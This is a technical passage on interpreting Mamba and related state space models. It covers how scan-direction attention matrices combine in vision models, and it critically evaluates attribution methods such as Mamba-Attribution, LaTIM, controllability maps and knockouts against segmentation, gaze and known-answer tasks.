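Each scan has a causal implicit attention matrix, but only in its own patch order. To combine the scans, one reorders each matrix back to image positions and adds the results. If $P_r$ is the permutation matrix that puts the patches into the order of scan $r$, and $\alpha^{(r)}$ is that scan's matrix, the combined matrix is

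$$M=\sum_r P_r^\top\,\alpha^{(r)}\,P_r .$$

Take a 2-by-2 image with patches 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Let all input and readout weights be 1, with a decay of 0.5 in the forward scan (1, 2, 3, 4) and 0.8 in the backward scan (4, 3, 2, 1). In its own order, the backward matrix is lower-triangular like any other. In image order it is upper-triangular, and the sum has no empty half:

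$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0.5&1&0&0\\0.25&0.5&1&0\\0.125&0.25&0.5&1\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}1&0.8&0.64&0.512\\0&1&0.8&0.64\\0&0&1&0.8\\0&0&0&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2&0.8&0.64&0.512\\0.5&2&0.8&0.64\\0.25&0.5&2&0.8\\0.125&0.25&0.5&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

Patches 2 and 3 both touch patch 1, but patch 3 has less weight in output 1 because it is one step further along the scan. Adding two column scans (1, 3, 2, 4 and its reverse) with the same decays removes this difference:

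$$M=\begin{bmatrix}4&1.44&1.44&1.024\\0.75&4&1.3&1.44\\0.75&1.3&4&1.44\\0.25&0.75&0.75&4\end{bmatrix}.$$

Adding the matrices for each scan direction matches the layer's computation only if all the scans read the same inputs. Vim has a separate convolution for each direction, so its two scan-only matrices multiply different inputs, and their sum is only approximate. Full-block matrices include the convolution and multiply the same input, so they can be added exactly, apart from biases.

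### What the sum hides

With Vim's two scans, every off-diagonal entry comes from a single scan, because patch $j$ comes before patch $i$ in exactly one of the two orders. Each such entry in VMamba, which uses four scans, is the sum of a term from one row scan and a term from one column scan, and these terms can have opposite signs. Suppose the input weights of both column scans in the example were −1. The weight of patch 4 in output 1 would then be $0.512-0.512=0$, and the weight of patch 3 in output 2 would be $0.8-0.5=0.3$.

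The zero is correct because patch 4 makes no net contribution to output 1 in this channel. But both scans carry its content there, and blocking the column scans would change the output by 0.512 times the value of patch 4. The 0.3 is also ambiguous, because two scans contributing 0.15 each would give the same entry. Telling these cases apart requires keeping the matrices separate or intervening on one direction at a time, as Kakati and Puhan did with VMamba.

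Summing the scans also inflates the diagonal relative to other entries. Every scan passes a patch's own content to its own output, so each diagonal entry in VMamba adds up four terms, while other entries add up two. In the four-scan example, the largest weight between different patches is 36% of the diagonal, compared with 80% in the backward scan alone. A heat map scaled to its largest value therefore makes the links between patches look fainter than in any one scan. Rollout also adds the identity matrix, which raises the diagonal from 4 to 5 and attributes even more of each output to the patch's own position.

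### Patterns that come from the scan order

Vim makes its prediction from a classification token, which sits either in the middle of the sequence or at one end. Ali and colleagues averaged the maps for this token over the whole test set and found that patches near the token had more influence in both versions. They suggest that a classification token without a position in the image might work better.

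Decay alone would produce this pattern, whatever the patches contained. With a decay of 0.8 per step, a patch ten steps from the token keeps 11% of its weight. "Nearby" here means near in the sequence. Halfway through a 14-by-14 grid, the token sits between the right end of the seventh row and the left end of the eighth, so its closest neighbours are at opposite edges of the picture.

Ali and colleagues also saw bands in the matrices of both Vim and a vision transformer, parallel to the diagonal and offset by the length of one image row. Flattening the grid puts vertical neighbours one row length apart, which explains the offset. A single constant decay would not produce the bands, because it would give a patch one row (14 steps) away less weight than a patch 13 steps away. The bands therefore suggest that the coefficients respond to the content or position of the patches.

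*Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) examined VMamba's combined matrices for 1,000 ImageNet images. In one block, a patch was linked most strongly to itself and to patches in its own row and column, while two other blocks showed roughly the reverse. In the matrices averaged over all the images, patches in the same row or column had similar patterns. This similarity was clearest in the early stages of the network and weaker in the last one, where the paper concludes that image content matters more.

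Four scans with a constant decay would produce a cross of this kind. On a 14-by-14 grid with a decay of 0.8 and all other weights equal to 1, a patch gives its right-hand neighbour a total weight of 0.84 and the patch diagonally below and to the right only 0.07. A cross is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about rows and columns.

To test the influence of scan order, the researchers retrained VMamba with diagonal, spiral and Morton orders (a Morton curve keeps nearby patches close together in the sequence). They conclude that patch order strongly affects how attention is distributed. Yet all three models reached at least 82% accuracy, about the same as the original. Two classifiers can therefore be about equally accurate but have different attention maps because they scan the image in different orders.

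*REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) used a coarser measure. It counted how many tokens had a nonzero gradient with respect to each of 49 patches and found that Mamba covers all of them, as an ordinary vision transformer does. This count shows which patches can affect which outputs, but not how strongly. With a decay of 0.8 per step, the weight remaining after 48 steps is about 0.00002, which this measure would count the same as a weight of 0.8.

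### Controllability maps

Scan order caused a more obvious problem for Mabrok and Zafari (2025) in *X-VMamba*. They borrowed controllability from control theory, where it describes how far inputs can steer a system's state. Their first version scored patch $k$ by the size of the matrix that carries it into the final state, which is the product of all later decays and $\bar B_k$. The heat maps concentrated in the corners of the image where scans start and end, because the patches a scan visits last decay the least.

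Mabrok and Zafari call this fading an artefact of the method. Most image classifiers of this kind average the outputs at all patches rather than using only the final state. The fading would be a real property of a Vim model with its classification token at the end, because that model's prediction depends on the output at that position.

Their second version follows the average. It adds up the size of a patch's contribution to its own output and to every later one:

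$$s_k=\sum_{j\ge k}\big\lVert C_j\,\bar A_j\cdots\bar A_{k+1}\,\bar B_k\big\rVert .$$

For a single channel, ignoring the direct term from each patch to its own output, this score is the sum of the absolute values in column $k$ of the scan-only matrix. The controllability map is therefore another summary of implicit attention. It uses whole columns and needs no classification token, unlike Rollout and Mamba-Attribution, which use that token's row. A third version uses a closed formula for diagonal recurrences and is faster.

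The scores still depend somewhat on scan order. In the forward scan of the 2-by-2 example, all patches have identical coefficients, but patch 1 scores 1.875 and patch 4 scores 1 because patch 1 influences more outputs. In a long scan, this affects only the last few patches, and the reverse scan partly offsets it.

Mabrok and Zafari applied the scores to MedMamba, a medical image classifier, using mammograms, skin photographs and microscope images of cells. Maps from early layers were diffuse, while those from deeper layers highlighted regions that matched diagnostic criteria. They call the method faithful by construction because a high score necessarily means high influence on the output.

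That claim is too strong. If a patch contributes 1 to one output and −1 to another, its effect on their average is zero, but its score is 2. Like the implicit attention matrix, the score is also limited because it holds the coefficients fixed and covers only one layer. Agreement with diagnostic criteria is evidence that the explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model's computation.

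### Overlap with object outlines

Ali et al. and Wolf et al. tested their maps on the ImageNet-Segmentation dataset, in which people have outlined the main object in each photograph. The main measure is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area the two cover together. If an object covers 40 patches and a map highlights 50, 30 of them on the object, the score is $30/60=50\%$. The table gives the mean scores for small versions of Vim and the transformer DeiT.

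| Method | Vim, scan-only | Vim, full-block | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.1 | 47.3 | 36.9 |
| Rollout | 51.5 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| Attribution | 54.2 | 62.5 | 60.6 |

Full-block matrices improved all three methods, and Mamba-Attribution then scored slightly higher than the transformer method of Chefer and colleagues. This lead may come from differences between the two classifiers rather than between the maps. Neither paper reports the score of a map that always highlights the centre.

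Wolf and colleagues also removed components from the full-block matrix one at a time. The classifier stayed the same and only the map changed:

| Matrix | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|
| Full block | 62.5 |
| Without activation | 62.4 |
| Without gate | 55.8 |
| Scan only | 53.2 |
| Without convolution | 50.6 |

The matrix without the convolution, which still includes the gate and the activation, scores 2.6 points lower than the scan alone. The gate is the more likely cause, since the activation hardly matters in the full matrix. However, adding the gate to a matrix that already has the convolution raises the score by 6.7 points.

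Wolf and colleagues don't explain this interaction, but smoothing might account for it. The gate lets a few channels dominate the average, which usually makes it noisier. The convolution smooths out the noise, and a smooth map better fits the connected region inside an object's outline. If so, the gate picks out useful channels, but the benefit shows only after smoothing. As in the deletion tests, checking this would require a blurred control map.

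Errors in the arithmetic can't account for the low scores. Leaving aside biases and the skip term, the matrix without the convolution gives the exact weights of the convolved values in the block's output, and the scan-only matrix is exact for the values that enter the scan. Of these changes, only dropping the activation makes the matrix fail to reproduce what the block computes, and it lowers the score by 0.1 points. Segmentation scores are therefore weak evidence of which matrix describes the computation correctly.

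### Visual Mamba trained without labels

The quality of a map also depends on how the model was trained. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares softmax attention, linear attention and a two-way Mamba-2 scan in vision models trained with DINO, which uses no labels. In DINO, a student network receives different crops of an image and learns to match the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a moving average of the student's.

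Their maps show how similar each patch's representation is to that of the classification token, so they are not implicit attention matrices. Yang and colleagues scored the maps on the validation set of ImageNet-S, which has 12,419 images with outlined objects, according to the supplement to *RNN as Linear Transformer*. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen object patch ranks above a randomly chosen background patch. Random maps score 50% on average.

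Softmax attention scored highest, followed by Mamba and then linear attention. In every type of model that Yang and colleagues tested, DINO training gave clearer maps than training with labels. The metric weakens these comparisons because they subtract any AUC below 50% from 100%, so a map that highlights exactly the background gets a perfect score.

They turned this correction off for two of their analyses. In the first, early layers scored below 50%, which they interpret as a focus on the background. In the second, they spread 12 register tokens (extra tokens that carry no part of the image) evenly through the sequence and made a map from each. Tokens near the middle gave clearer maps and better classification accuracy. In the supplement, they compare the registers to attention heads, since some respond to the whole image and others to particular regions. They also report there that a small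 model reached 77.2% accuracy when classifying from a token in the middle, against 75.9% when averaging the outputs at all patches.

The three architectures ranked in the same order on other tasks. On ADE20K, a benchmark for labelling every pixel of a scene, softmax attention reached a mean intersection over union of 43.2%, Mamba 38.0% and linear attention 29.2%. Simple classifiers fitted to their frozen features reached 78.2%, 78.1% and 74.7% accuracy on ImageNet, respectively.

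Yang and colleagues explain this order by matrix rank, but their explanation fails for Mamba-2. In blocks of 256 by 256 tokens away from the diagonal, softmax attention can reach rank 256, and linear attention with keys of length 64 can reach rank 64. For Mamba-2 with 64 state numbers, they give a limit of 64 times the rank of the decay mask, and they take the mask's rank to be well above 1. But Mamba-2 has a single decay per step, so its mask has rank 1 in every such block, as Dao and Gu's semiseparable structure implies. The second scan doesn't raise the limit, because each of these blocks comes from only one direction. Mamba-2 therefore has the same limit as linear attention, and its advantage must come from something else, such as the decay itself, the convolution or the gate.

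### Comparison with human gaze

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* compares maps with gaze recordings from three tasks. For birds, 25 non-experts studied a pair of similar species and then had three seconds to classify a new picture. For chest X-rays, one radiologist read 1,083 images. For faces, 20 people looked freely at 120 pictures for three seconds each. None of the classifiers was trained on the gaze data.

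The study used a different explanation method for each architecture: Grad-CAM and two related methods for ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), the method of Chefer and colleagues for a vision transformer, and MambaLRP for Vim. Differences between architectures therefore can't be separated from differences between methods. The table gives two measures on the test images. Overlap is a chi-square similarity that runs from −1 to 1, and correlation is the Pearson coefficient between the map and gaze density.

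| Images | Measure | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | Transformer | Vim, MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Overlap | 0.47 | 0.29 | −0.36 |
| Birds | Correlation | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| X-rays | Overlap | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| X-rays | Correlation | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Faces | Overlap | 0.51 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| Faces | Correlation | 0.68 | 0.46 | −0.11 |

Vim's maps agreed least with gaze on birds and faces. On X-rays, they had by far the highest overlap with gaze, but their correlation with it was about zero. The paper interprets this to mean that the X-ray maps find the right region but don't show how important each part of it is.

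A nearly uniform map would give the same result. If the radiologist's gaze is three times as dense in one half of the image as in the other, a uniform map has an overlap of 0.87 with the gaze, and a uniform map with a little random noise has a correlation of about zero. Scoring a uniform map on the same images would show whether Vim's maps contain information about where the radiologist looked.

Agreement with gaze didn't follow accuracy either. Vim's maps overlapped with gaze much more than the transformer's did on X-rays, but Vim classified only 63.6% of the images correctly, against 81.3% for the transformer. On birds, Vim and ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate (84.3% and 84.5%), but their maps correlated with gaze at 0.13 and 0.74. Freezing most of the transformer's weights during training on X-rays raised its overlap from 0.08 to 0.56, but lowered its accuracy to 73.8% and its correlation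 with gaze from 0.16 to −0.04.

### When a faithful map should miss the object

People looked mostly at the nose and the area around the eyes, while the ResNet-50 maps emphasized the mouth and cheeks. The network recognized 96.3% of the expressions, and the mouth is a good clue to whether someone is smiling. Its maps may well accurately show which regions it used, even though they differ from where people looked.

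Scoring maps against object outlines raises the same difficulty. If a classifier recognizes dogs by the grass around them, a faithful map doesn't overlap the dog, so segmentation scores would favour an unfaithful map that traces the dog. This matters for Mamba-Attribution because Ali and colleagues used segmentation scores to support some of its design choices, such as setting negative products to zero.

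Overlap is stronger evidence of faithfulness when separate evidence shows that the model relies on the object. One could replace the background of each photograph and keep only the images that the model still classifies the same way, but neither Ali and colleagues nor Wolf and colleagues describe such a filter. Their results show how far overlap and faithfulness can diverge. For raw attention, switching from scan-only to full-block matrices more than doubled the gap in the deletion tests, while the share of pixels that the maps correctly assigned to object or background rose only from 67.64% to 67.66%.

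## Tasks where the relevant tokens are known in advance

In some text tasks, we know which tokens a model must use, whereas an image classifier may not use the outlined object. For example, when a model repeats a random string, only the string's seventh token determines the seventh token of the copy, so a model that copies reliably must use it. Researchers can therefore check an attention map against the known tokens, without the unnatural inputs that deletion tests create.

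This reasoning applies only when the model answers correctly, since a wrong answer may come from a different token. Even then, it identifies the token but not the position where the model reads it, because a convolution or an earlier layer may already have copied the content of token 7 to position 8.

### Contribution vectors instead of averaged weights

Pitorro and Treviso tested their method, *LaTIM* (ACL 2025), on tasks where the relevant tokens are known in advance. LaTIM follows each token through all the channels and the final projection and measures the resulting vector, instead of averaging weights over channels.

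Let $p_j$ be the vector of token $j$ after the block's first projection, and let $f_k$ hold every channel's convolution weight for the token $k$ steps back. The convolution has width $w$, so it spreads token $j$ over positions $j$ to $j+w-1$. The part of the scan's output at $i$ that comes from token $j$, and its contribution to the block's output, are

$$v_{i\leftarrow j}=\sum_{l=j}^{\min(i,\,j+w-1)}\alpha_{il}\odot s(f_{l-j}\odot p_j),\qquad T_i(x_j)=W_{\text{out}}\,(g_i\odot v_{i\leftarrow j}).$$

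Here $\alpha_{il}$ holds the scan weights of all channels (including the skip weight when $l=i$), $g_i$ is the output gate, $W_{\text{out}}$ is the final projection, and $s$ stands in for the SiLU activation. Because LaTIM includes the final projection, it shows whether a token's weights of 0.8 and −0.8 in two channels add up or cancel in the output, which an average of the weights doesn't show. Like implicit attention, LaTIM holds the coefficients fixed, so it covers only the value path.

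The approximation comes from $s$, because SiLU acts on the sum of several tokens' contributions, and SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. Pitorro and Treviso tried several substitutes, including Taylor expansions, and got the smallest error by applying SiLU to each contribution separately. The error can still be large. If the current token contributes 3 and the previous one −3, the true activation is 0, but the separate activations are 2.86 and −0.14, which add to 2.72.

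LaTIM removes the error by fading SiLU out of a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters during further training on web text. With SiLU in place, the average error per layer grew from 0.21 in the first third of the network to 0.57 in the last third. Without it, the error was zero, and the model translated about equally well after fine-tuning (a COMET quality score of 83.3, against 83.4). But this exact decomposition applies only to the modified model. Wolf and colleagues' treatment of SiLU, which multiplies each contribution by the sigmoid of the total, would make the decomposition of the original model exact apart from biases. In the example, it gives 1.5 and −1.5. LaTIM already treats the normalization in Mamba-2 this way, as scaling by a known factor.

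A map needs one number per pair of tokens, and the simplest choice is the length of $T_i(x_j)$. A second choice, ALTI, comes from work on Transformers and measures how much the output $y_i$ shrinks without the contribution:

$$c_{ij}\propto\max\big(0,\;\lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big).$$

Vector length and ALTI can disagree. Suppose the output $(3,1)$ is the sum of $(3,-1)$ from token 1 and $(0,2)$ from token 2. The lengths are 3.16 and 2, but ALTI gives token 2 a score of zero because removing it leaves $(3,-1)$, which has the same size as $(3,1)$. The third option, ALTI-Logit, measures how much each contribution raises the score of a chosen output word and combines all the layers.

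### Copying a string

For the copying test, Pitorro and Treviso trained eight-layer models with 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator. They scored each map by how well it ranked the correct pairs of source and copied tokens above all other pairs. The table gives the AUC and the average precision, which penalizes errors near the top of the ranking more heavily. The implicit attention baselines follow Ali and colleagues. MambaLRP exists only for the original Mamba.

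| Method | Mamba, AUC | Mamba, average precision | Mamba-2, AUC | Mamba-2, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | – | – |
| LaTIM, length | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Implicit attention clearly contains information about the copying. A random map would have an average precision of about 0.06, because three diagonals make up about 6% of the entries in a 50-by-50 block. LaTIM does better than implicit attention, especially on Mamba-2. MambaLRP, which beat implicit attention in the deletion tests, has an AUC below the 0.5 expected from a random map. Combining all the layers can't fully explain this, since ALTI-Logit also combines them.

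A strict answer key would mark one source token for each copied token. Pitorro and Treviso counted three diagonals as correct after seeing that their models' maps followed a band around the diagonal, so their key was partly fitted to some of the maps it was meant to judge. The wider key may still be fair, because the convolution can shift content by a position or two, but the task alone doesn't justify it.

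The baselines also use scan-only matrices, and the comparison doesn't include Wolf and colleagues' full-block matrices. LaTIM's lead could therefore come from including more of the block, replacing averages with vectors, or both.

Pitorro and Treviso initialized layer 4 with a method from *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2024). The method sets the decays close to 1 and makes the readout weights resemble the input weights, so the layer starts out close to linear attention and similar tokens attend to each other. This made it easier to see in a single layer how the model does the task.

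Trockman and colleagues compared models that failed and succeeded at copying. In a Mamba model that failed on 50-character strings, the channel-averaged maps mostly covered only recent tokens. In a model that learned to copy after starting from their initialization, one layer's map had the same structure as the attention map of a successful hybrid. This evidence is useful because the maps differed along with the behaviour, although Trockman and colleagues judged the patterns by eye.

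### Word alignment in translation

In translation, the answer key is a word alignment, which records which source word each translated word corresponds to. Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned Mamba and Mamba-2 models with 130 and 370 million parameters to translate German and French into English. They scored the maps by alignment error rate. If a map proposes ten links, the key has ten, and six agree, the error rate is $1-\frac{2\cdot6}{10+10}=0.4$. The table gives the error rates for German sentences aligned by people:

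| Method | Layers | Mamba 130M | Mamba 370M | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 370M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention | Best one | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Mamba-Attribution | Best one | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| LaTIM, length | Best one | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | Best one | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MambaLRP | All | 0.50 | 0.47 | – | – |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | All | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

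Implicit attention does far worse here than LaTIM. On two larger sets, where an automatic aligner produced the reference alignments, implicit attention had an error rate of 0.69 to 0.80, compared with 0.35 to 0.49 when the lengths of LaTIM's vectors were used as scores. MambaLRP almost matches LaTIM on the human alignments without requiring a choice of layer, whereas LaTIM's own method of combining layers does much worse.

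Alignment is a weaker standard than copying, however. A model can often guess the next English word from the English words before it, without reading the German counterpart. It may also read a German word from a later position, where an earlier layer has combined it with its context. A map that correctly shows either of these would score worse. LaTIM recovers the correspondence between words much better than averaged weights do, which would be surprising if its vectors had little to do with the computation, but the remaining errors aren't necessarily errors of the map.

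### A number hidden in a text

The retrieval experiments used pretrained Mamba-2 models without fine-tuning. In one task, the text assigns numbers to made-up names such as "itchy-obligation", and the model has to return the number for one name. With 1,024 tokens of text, the 370-million-parameter model was right every time with one name, but only 57.6% of the time with two and 33.1% with four. It did better when the requested name came first (65.4% against 47.3% with two names). Pitorro and Treviso write in their main text that accuracy declined in this case, but their table shows an increase.

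The LaTIM paper compares its map with the implicit attention map for a prompt on which the model returned the number belonging to the wrong name. LaTIM highlighted both the returned number and the correct one, while implicit attention highlighted words such as "determined" and "mentioned". When the model answers wrongly, a faithful map should highlight whatever misled it, so LaTIM's map is more believable, but this is a single example. In another task, the model had to list the most frequent words in a passage. One word occurred 68 times, and LaTIM gave its first few occurrences much higher scores than the rest. The paper suggests that this drop in scores explains why the model miscounts, but does not test the explanation by intervening on the model.

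### How a small Mamba recalls a value

Associative recall lets researchers compare an implicit attention map with a complete mechanism for solving a task. A model reads pairs of keys and values, such as A 6 B 3 C 7, then sees a key again and has to return its value. The multi-query version includes several such queries. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues worked out how one Mamba layer could do this, then looked for that mechanism in trained models. Two of them, Lior Wolf and Itamar Zimerman, had also helped develop implicit attention.

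They used a simplified layer with no decay, gate or activation, which leaves linear attention after a convolution. In the predicted mechanism, the convolution places each token next to the one before it. The input weight at position $j$ then comes from the previous token, the readout weight comes from the current token, and the content carried forward is the current token. If each token is a vector with a single 1 in its own coordinate,

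$$\alpha_{ij}=x_{j-1}\cdot x_i,\qquad y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,x_j .$$

In the sequence A 6 B 3 B, the layer at the final B should attend to positions whose previous token was B. Only position 4 qualifies, so the last row of the ideal map is $(0,0,0,1,0)$ and the output is 3.

Many different weight settings compute the same function, so Koren and colleagues examined products of weight matrices that are the same for all of them. In trained linear models, these products compared the current token only with earlier tokens' predecessors and passed on only the current token's content, almost exactly as predicted. The implicit attention maps of models of several sizes also looked like the ideal map, apart from some noise. This comparison is visual, but the weight products support it, so this is the best evidence so far that an implicit attention matrix can show a mechanism.

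Even here, the map leaves out a necessary token. Replacing the first B with another key would lose the answer, yet B has zero weight in the last row because it acts through the coefficient path, by setting the input weight at position 4. LaTIM would also give it zero. A full-block map averaged over channels would give B and 3 a weight of 0.5 each, but only because half of the channels carry B's content, and the final projection discards those channels. A method that passes credit back through the keys, as Liang and colleagues do for Gated DeltaNet, could in principle credit B for setting the input weight.

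Removing parts of the layer one at a time shows that this task needs little of Mamba. With 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 128, a one-layer model stayed at 100% accuracy without the decay, gate and activation. Without the convolution, it fell to 6%, about the same as guessing among the 16 values. Because the task doesn't need the decay, the close match between map and mechanism doesn't test the accumulated decay in Mamba's matrices.

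### What the compressed state adds

The exact mechanism needs a state with one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary. Real models have to compress keys to length $N$ and values to length $D$. Keys that should have nothing in common then overlap slightly, which produces the noise in the maps. Koren and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the accuracy with $F$ facts and a vocabulary of size $V$:

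$$p\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aF+N}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $a$ is 1 for a single query and about 1.25 for several. For 16 facts, 1,024 words, $N=16$ and $D=64$, it predicts 95% accuracy on multi-query recall. Halving $D$ lowers the prediction to 52%. The noise in the map depends mainly on $N$, so the maps of the two models could look almost the same although one is right far more often. The missing information concerns how reliably the model can turn the retrieved vector back into a word.

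The map also doesn't show how the state stores the facts, because two different storage schemes have the same ideal map. Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table. The state's entries look random, and each fact affects all of them, but projecting the state back onto the vocabulary reveals the stored pairs. Earlier, *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) constructed a solution that instead gives every key its own slot.

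Another solution replaces Mamba's recurrence with S4D, a version of S4 with a diagonal decay. S4D's scan-only matrix, like S4's, is the same for every text, so it can't pick out the relevant fact. That selection has to happen in other parts of the block.

Repeated keys make the single-layer map less informative. Koren and colleagues gave each key several values in turn and asked models for the latest one. One-layer linear models did no better than picking one of the key's values at random, while two-layer models solved the task. Their explanation is that the first layer looks up the old value and the second stores the difference between the new value and the old one. If so, the second layer gives the old and new occurrences equal weight, and the old value cancels out in the sum. A reader of that layer's map would think the model had mixed the two values.

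### Where trained models put the key

Models that solve the same task can also use different mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven architectures on recall with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192. They corrupted the relevant key, then restored the original hidden state at one position at a time to see which positions held information about the key.

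In the largest Mamba tested, corrupting the key reduced the probability of the correct answer from 90.3% to 4.9%. Restoring the second layer's input at the query brought it back to 90.3%, while restoring it at the value did almost nothing, so the first layer had already completed the retrieval. DeltaNet behaved the same way. Its probability of the correct answer was 84.8% before the corruption and 84.7% after the same restoration at the query. In the Transformer, the key's information first moved to the value, and the second layer retrieved it from there.

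In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task to any useful degree, the short convolution in the first layer moved the key's information to the next key rather than to the value. Given A 6 B 3, for example, the model stored the fact about A at B. A scan-only map of such a model should highlight B when the query is A. Scoring the map against the values' positions would count this as an error, even though the scan did read from B. Full-block matrices and LaTIM can trace the value back through the convolution to its own token.

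Koren and colleagues didn't see this variant in their maps, and their default setup rules it out because its convolution has width 2, which reaches from a key to its value but not to the next key. Mamba usually uses width 4, so the match between their trained and ideal maps may not hold for scan-only maps of ordinary Mamba layers, even on the same task.

Arora and colleagues also designed a task with strings generated from a random grammar, in which related tokens needn't be adjacent. Mamba learned it even without convolutions, giving the correct answer a probability of 93.4%. In that case it used two layers, as the Transformer did, so a map of either layer would show only half of the mechanism.

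These experiments located information in DeltaNet but didn't extract its implicit attention matrix. No study appears to have scored the matrices of RWKV or gated linear attention on known-answer tasks. Pitorro and Treviso expect LaTIM to extend to DeltaNet and mLSTM, but they tested it only on the two versions of Mamba.

### From one retrieval step to a pretrained model

Deeper models spread storage across their layers even on simple recall. In the linear models of Koren and colleagues, accuracy depended on the number of layers times the state size per layer. A one-layer model with 12 state numbers per channel and a four-layer model with three per channel in each layer both reached about 38%. The attention map of one layer in the deeper model therefore shows only part of the storage that produces the answer.

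Some evidence suggests that parts of the mechanism also appear in pretrained models. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* examines sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. Layer 39 was a bottleneck, and its convolutions shifted the names one position forward, much as convolutions shift keys in the recall models. Trockman and colleagues report that some layers of pretrained Mamba models come to resemble linear attention without any special initialization.

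Behavioural evidence is consistent with this but less specific. Koren and colleagues gave pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters lists of random letter strings paired with numbers. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, as it would with almost any fixed-size memory. The largest model did best, but the smaller ones didn't rank consistently by size. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) found that Mamba recalls items best from the beginning and end of a sequence. The recall formula doesn't predict this pattern because it treats all stored facts alike.

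None of these results compares a pretrained model's implicit attention with an independently established mechanism. LaTIM's tests come closest, but an alignment is only a guess about what the model uses, and the retrieval maps are individual examples. A stronger test would check whether the names' weights in a layer's full-block matrix match those required by a circuit found through intervention, such as the one around layer 39. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and Ran-Milo, 2025) instead blocked connections between tokens while Mamba models recalled facts.

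## Blocking token-to-token connections and measuring the effect

A knockout cuts chosen connections between tokens while the model runs. It is the most direct test of whether information follows the route shown in an attention map.

### Removing an entry

In a Transformer, researchers block token $i$ from attending to token $j$ by setting the pair's attention score to minus infinity, which makes its softmax weight zero. They usually do this in every head of several consecutive layers and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer. Geva and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 to trace how Transformers recall facts.

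A recurrent layer has no score to change, but the scan-only matrix shows how much to subtract from each channel's output:

$$\tilde y_i=y_i-\alpha_{ij}\,x_j .$$

Blocking the connection from token $j$ to output $i$ is the same as setting entry $(i,j)$ of the implicit attention matrix to zero. In the three-token Mamba example, cutting the connection from token 1 to output 3 removes $-0.62\times2=-1.24$ and changes the output from −4.04 to −2.8. The state doesn't change, so token 1 could still affect the output at a fourth token.

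The other weights in the row also stay the same. In softmax attention, masking a token with 90% of a row's weight multiplies every other weight by ten, so a knockout can disturb a Transformer much more than it disturbs Mamba.

### Copies that a cut leaves behind

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried this subtraction on Mamba-2.8B. The model could often still use information from the blocked token when copying text or recalling facts. They attribute this to the short convolution, which covers four tokens. The convolution also mixes token $j$ into the scan inputs at the next three positions, and those inputs reach output $i$ through their own entries in the matrix.

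Cutting a connection can increase the magnitude of a token's contribution. In the earlier convolution example, token 2's weight of −0.04 in output 3 was the sum of 0.16 through position 2 and −0.2 through position 3. Setting the scan-only entry for position 2 to zero removes only the 0.16, which leaves token 2 with a weight of −0.2, five times as large in magnitude as before.

Sharma and colleagues didn't also subtract the copies, because the SiLU activation after the convolution makes it hard to separate one token's contribution from the others. The full-block matrix avoids this problem by holding the sigmoid inside SiLU at its computed value, so subtracting $H_{ij}x_j$ would remove all the copies at once. No published knockout of Mamba appears to have done this.

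Trained models use the copies. *Towards Universality* (2024) studied induction, in which a model that has read A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. It used path patching, which replaces activations along chosen paths with activations from a corrupted run. In a small Mamba model, layer 17 mattered most. Replacing that layer's convolved vector one position after the first B sharply lowered the model's score for B, while replacing it at other positions made little difference. Cutting the layer's scan entry at B's own position would therefore have missed the connection the model relied on.

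A knockout also doesn't block a token's influence on the coefficients. In the earlier decay example, cutting token 2's entry would change nothing, because that token acted only by setting the decay. Subtracting full-block entries wouldn't help either, because the model has already computed the coefficients with the token present.

Sharma and colleagues intervened more broadly by replacing the token's vector, before the convolution, with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The layer computes its coefficients from the convolved vectors, so this changes both the value path and the coefficient path. But it blocks the token from all later tokens, not just one, and the average vector produces its own decay and input weight.

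They blocked connections for 700 facts, ten layers at a time. Blocking the subject (such as "Eiffel Tower") lowered the probability of the correct answer in the early layers, where the model probably assembles a name from several tokens, and in layers 43 to 48 of 64. Blocking the other words in the early and middle layers lowered the probability by up to 50%.

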